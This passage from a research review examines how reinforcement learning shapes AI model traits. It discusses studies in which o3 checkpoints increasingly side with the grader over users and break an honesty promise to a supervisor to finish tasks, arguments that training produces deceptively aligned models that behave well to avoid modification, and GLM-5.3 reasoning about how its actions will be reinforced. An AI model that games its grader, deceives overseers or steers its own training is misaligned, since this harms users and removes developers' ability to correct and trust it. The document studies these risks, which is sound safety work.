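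That match is weaker evidence for a theory than it appears. When the trait score is fixed, the Price equation follows from the definitions of ω and the average, so it holds for any update. Calculating ω also requires the updated model. The experiment confirms that researchers can estimate the terms from samples, which is useful for monitoring, but predicting a trait requires a way to predict ω.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, investigates the underlying causes. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

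Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, proposes that more diverse RL makes a model more likely to develop reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on it. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough, probably because it helps in many more environments than a skill specific to a few of them.

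The formula from the Beam report shows roughly how this could happen. Suppose developers divide a fixed number of batches equally among K environments. Then 1/K of the batches reinforce a skill that helps in only one environment, while all of them reinforce a general strategy. If both have the same advantage when they appear, the general strategy initially grows faster once K exceeds the ratio of the local skill's starting frequency to its own. With local skills at 1% and the general strategy at 0.001%, this takes more than 1,000 environments. The boundary is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and it is nearly straight in the toy model in *Physics of RL*. Lambert puts the number of environments in current training at about a million, so even a very rare general strategy could initially grow faster than local skills, as long as the model samples it at all.

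However, other strategies besides seeking reward also work everywhere. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic transfers well between environments, and someone agreed in a reply that the same probably holds for most of the abstract reasoning that developers want. Varied environments could therefore favour general competence as much as reward-seeking. Which grows faster depends on how common each is at the start and how much reward it adds, and we can't determine either from the argument about variety.

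### Siding with the grader

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. One might write working code because users want it, and another because it expects the grader to test the code. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both earn the same reward. The penalised optimum is a distribution over answers, so we can't use it to distinguish between the two models.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second set described the reverse. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the two copies wrote. If a model follows the grader, its style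 should switch when the grader's supposed preference does. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. As a check, the researchers trained other models to please a particular party, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified that party.

They applied this test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during RL. Comparisons that left out the grader, such as users against leadership, changed little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing the documents.

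A second test put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and it could finish the task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

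The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The change in the gap is therefore more informative than the rates themselves. The trend varied between the coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the documents could have favoured one party.

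The evidence comes from a single run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, using published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what caused the effect in o3. But it suggests that RL does not increase reward-seeking under every training recipe, and that predicting reward-seeking would require knowing more than that developers trained for reward.

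### Arguments about deceptive models

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, for example by preventing developers from modifying it. During training, it looks almost the same as a model that shares its developers' aims. Whether training produces a deceptive model therefore depends on other differences between models that earn equal reward. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that deception is likely whether path dependence is high or low, but for different reasons.

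For cases where the path of training affects the result, Hubinger asks which series of small improvements is easiest. A model first acquires goals that only roughly match the training objective, while its knowledge of the world keeps improving. Once it understands that it is in training, its behaviour can improve in two ways. Its goals could come to refer to its own representation of what developers want, or they could become long-term, which would give it a reason to do well in training for now. Hubinger thinks the second change is easier, because the first requires the goals to refer to exactly the right thing, and the training data might fit "whatever this person says" and "whatever the head of the company says" equally well.

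Robert Kirk questions both halves of this argument. He argues that long-term goals are useful only to a model that can already plan over long periods, so the second change may not be simple. He also expects a model's goals to use the same internal concepts as its knowledge. If so, its goals could improve as its understanding of the training objective improved, and no large gap would open between the two.

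For the case where the training path does not matter, Hubinger asks which model is simplest, measured by how precisely one must specify its location in the space of all models. This is close to the volume hypothesis. A deceptive model could have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, whereas an aligned model's goal has to match the objective. Deceptive models are slower, since they have to work out from their real goal what behaviour training rewards. But Hubinger expects that favouring speed strongly enough to select aligned models would make the models less capable.

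Kirk replies that a deceptive model also has to represent the training objective to act on it. An aligned model's goal then only needs to point to that representation, so it may be no more complex than the deceptive model's goal. Simplicity or volume alone can also be a poor guide to the result of training. Pakman and colleagues found that small classifiers trained on little data differed substantially from the solutions with the most volume. And RL starts from a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, so how simple a goal is for a randomly initialised network may matter less than how readily the pretrained model adopts it.

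When asked for numbers, Hubinger estimated about a 90% chance that scaling up RL in complex environments indefinitely would eventually produce deceptive alignment, and about a 70% chance for language modelling, but warned readers not to take these figures too seriously. Hubinger also doubted that doubling or quadrupling the pressure against deception would change much, because that would shift the odds by only a factor of two or four, and either deceptive or non-deceptive models are probably favored by much more than that.

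Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, points out that the path may not affect the final model, even if it determines which kind of model appears first. If SGD consistently favours one kind, and the network has enough dimensions for SGD to get from the other kind to that one, long training will end with the favoured kind. A deceptive model that forms early could be "ground down" into a reward-seeker, because it wastes effort on extra reasoning. A reward-seeker could also become a deceptive model with a simpler goal.

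The strength of this effect depends on how long training lasts and whether a penalty limits it. Suppose the extra reasoning lowers a deceptive model's reward by 0.01 per answer. In idealised RL, the model's odds fall by a factor of exp(0.01t) after time t. At t = 20, which corresponds to β = 0.05, they are only 18% lower, but at t = 1,000 they are about 22,000 times lower. If the two kinds of model earn exactly the same reward, this effect disappears, and only side effects of training such as weight decay and noise can favour one of them. These side effects can be weak, because Mutlu's pairs of digit classifiers remained different after tens of thousands of identical updates. Carlsmith accepts that early differences might last, and says that discussions of the subject usually assume they do.

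In Hubinger's example, a model that wants gold coins in the current episode comes to want them for all time through one simple change. Carlsmith also objects that SGD moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and it isn't clear that a goal with a slightly longer horizon earns slightly more. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection but cannot rule out that a high-dimensional network offers a smooth route. Deceptive goals may also be easy to reach because many different goals would motivate deception. But earlier training has already pushed the model towards the intended goal, so that goal may be even closer.

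Under RL, deceptive reasoning could also become more common without a smooth change in goals, if the model produces it often enough for training to reinforce it and earns a high reward when it does. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found part of this reasoning in an existing model. In ordinary evaluations that did not mention training, GLM-5.3 occasionally wrote that its actions might be reinforced and took this into account when deciding what to do. In the paper's examples, the goals it seemed to be protecting were ones its developers would want. But a model that reasons this way can influence which of its behaviours training reinforces, and neither the Gibbs formula nor the simple growth equations account for that.
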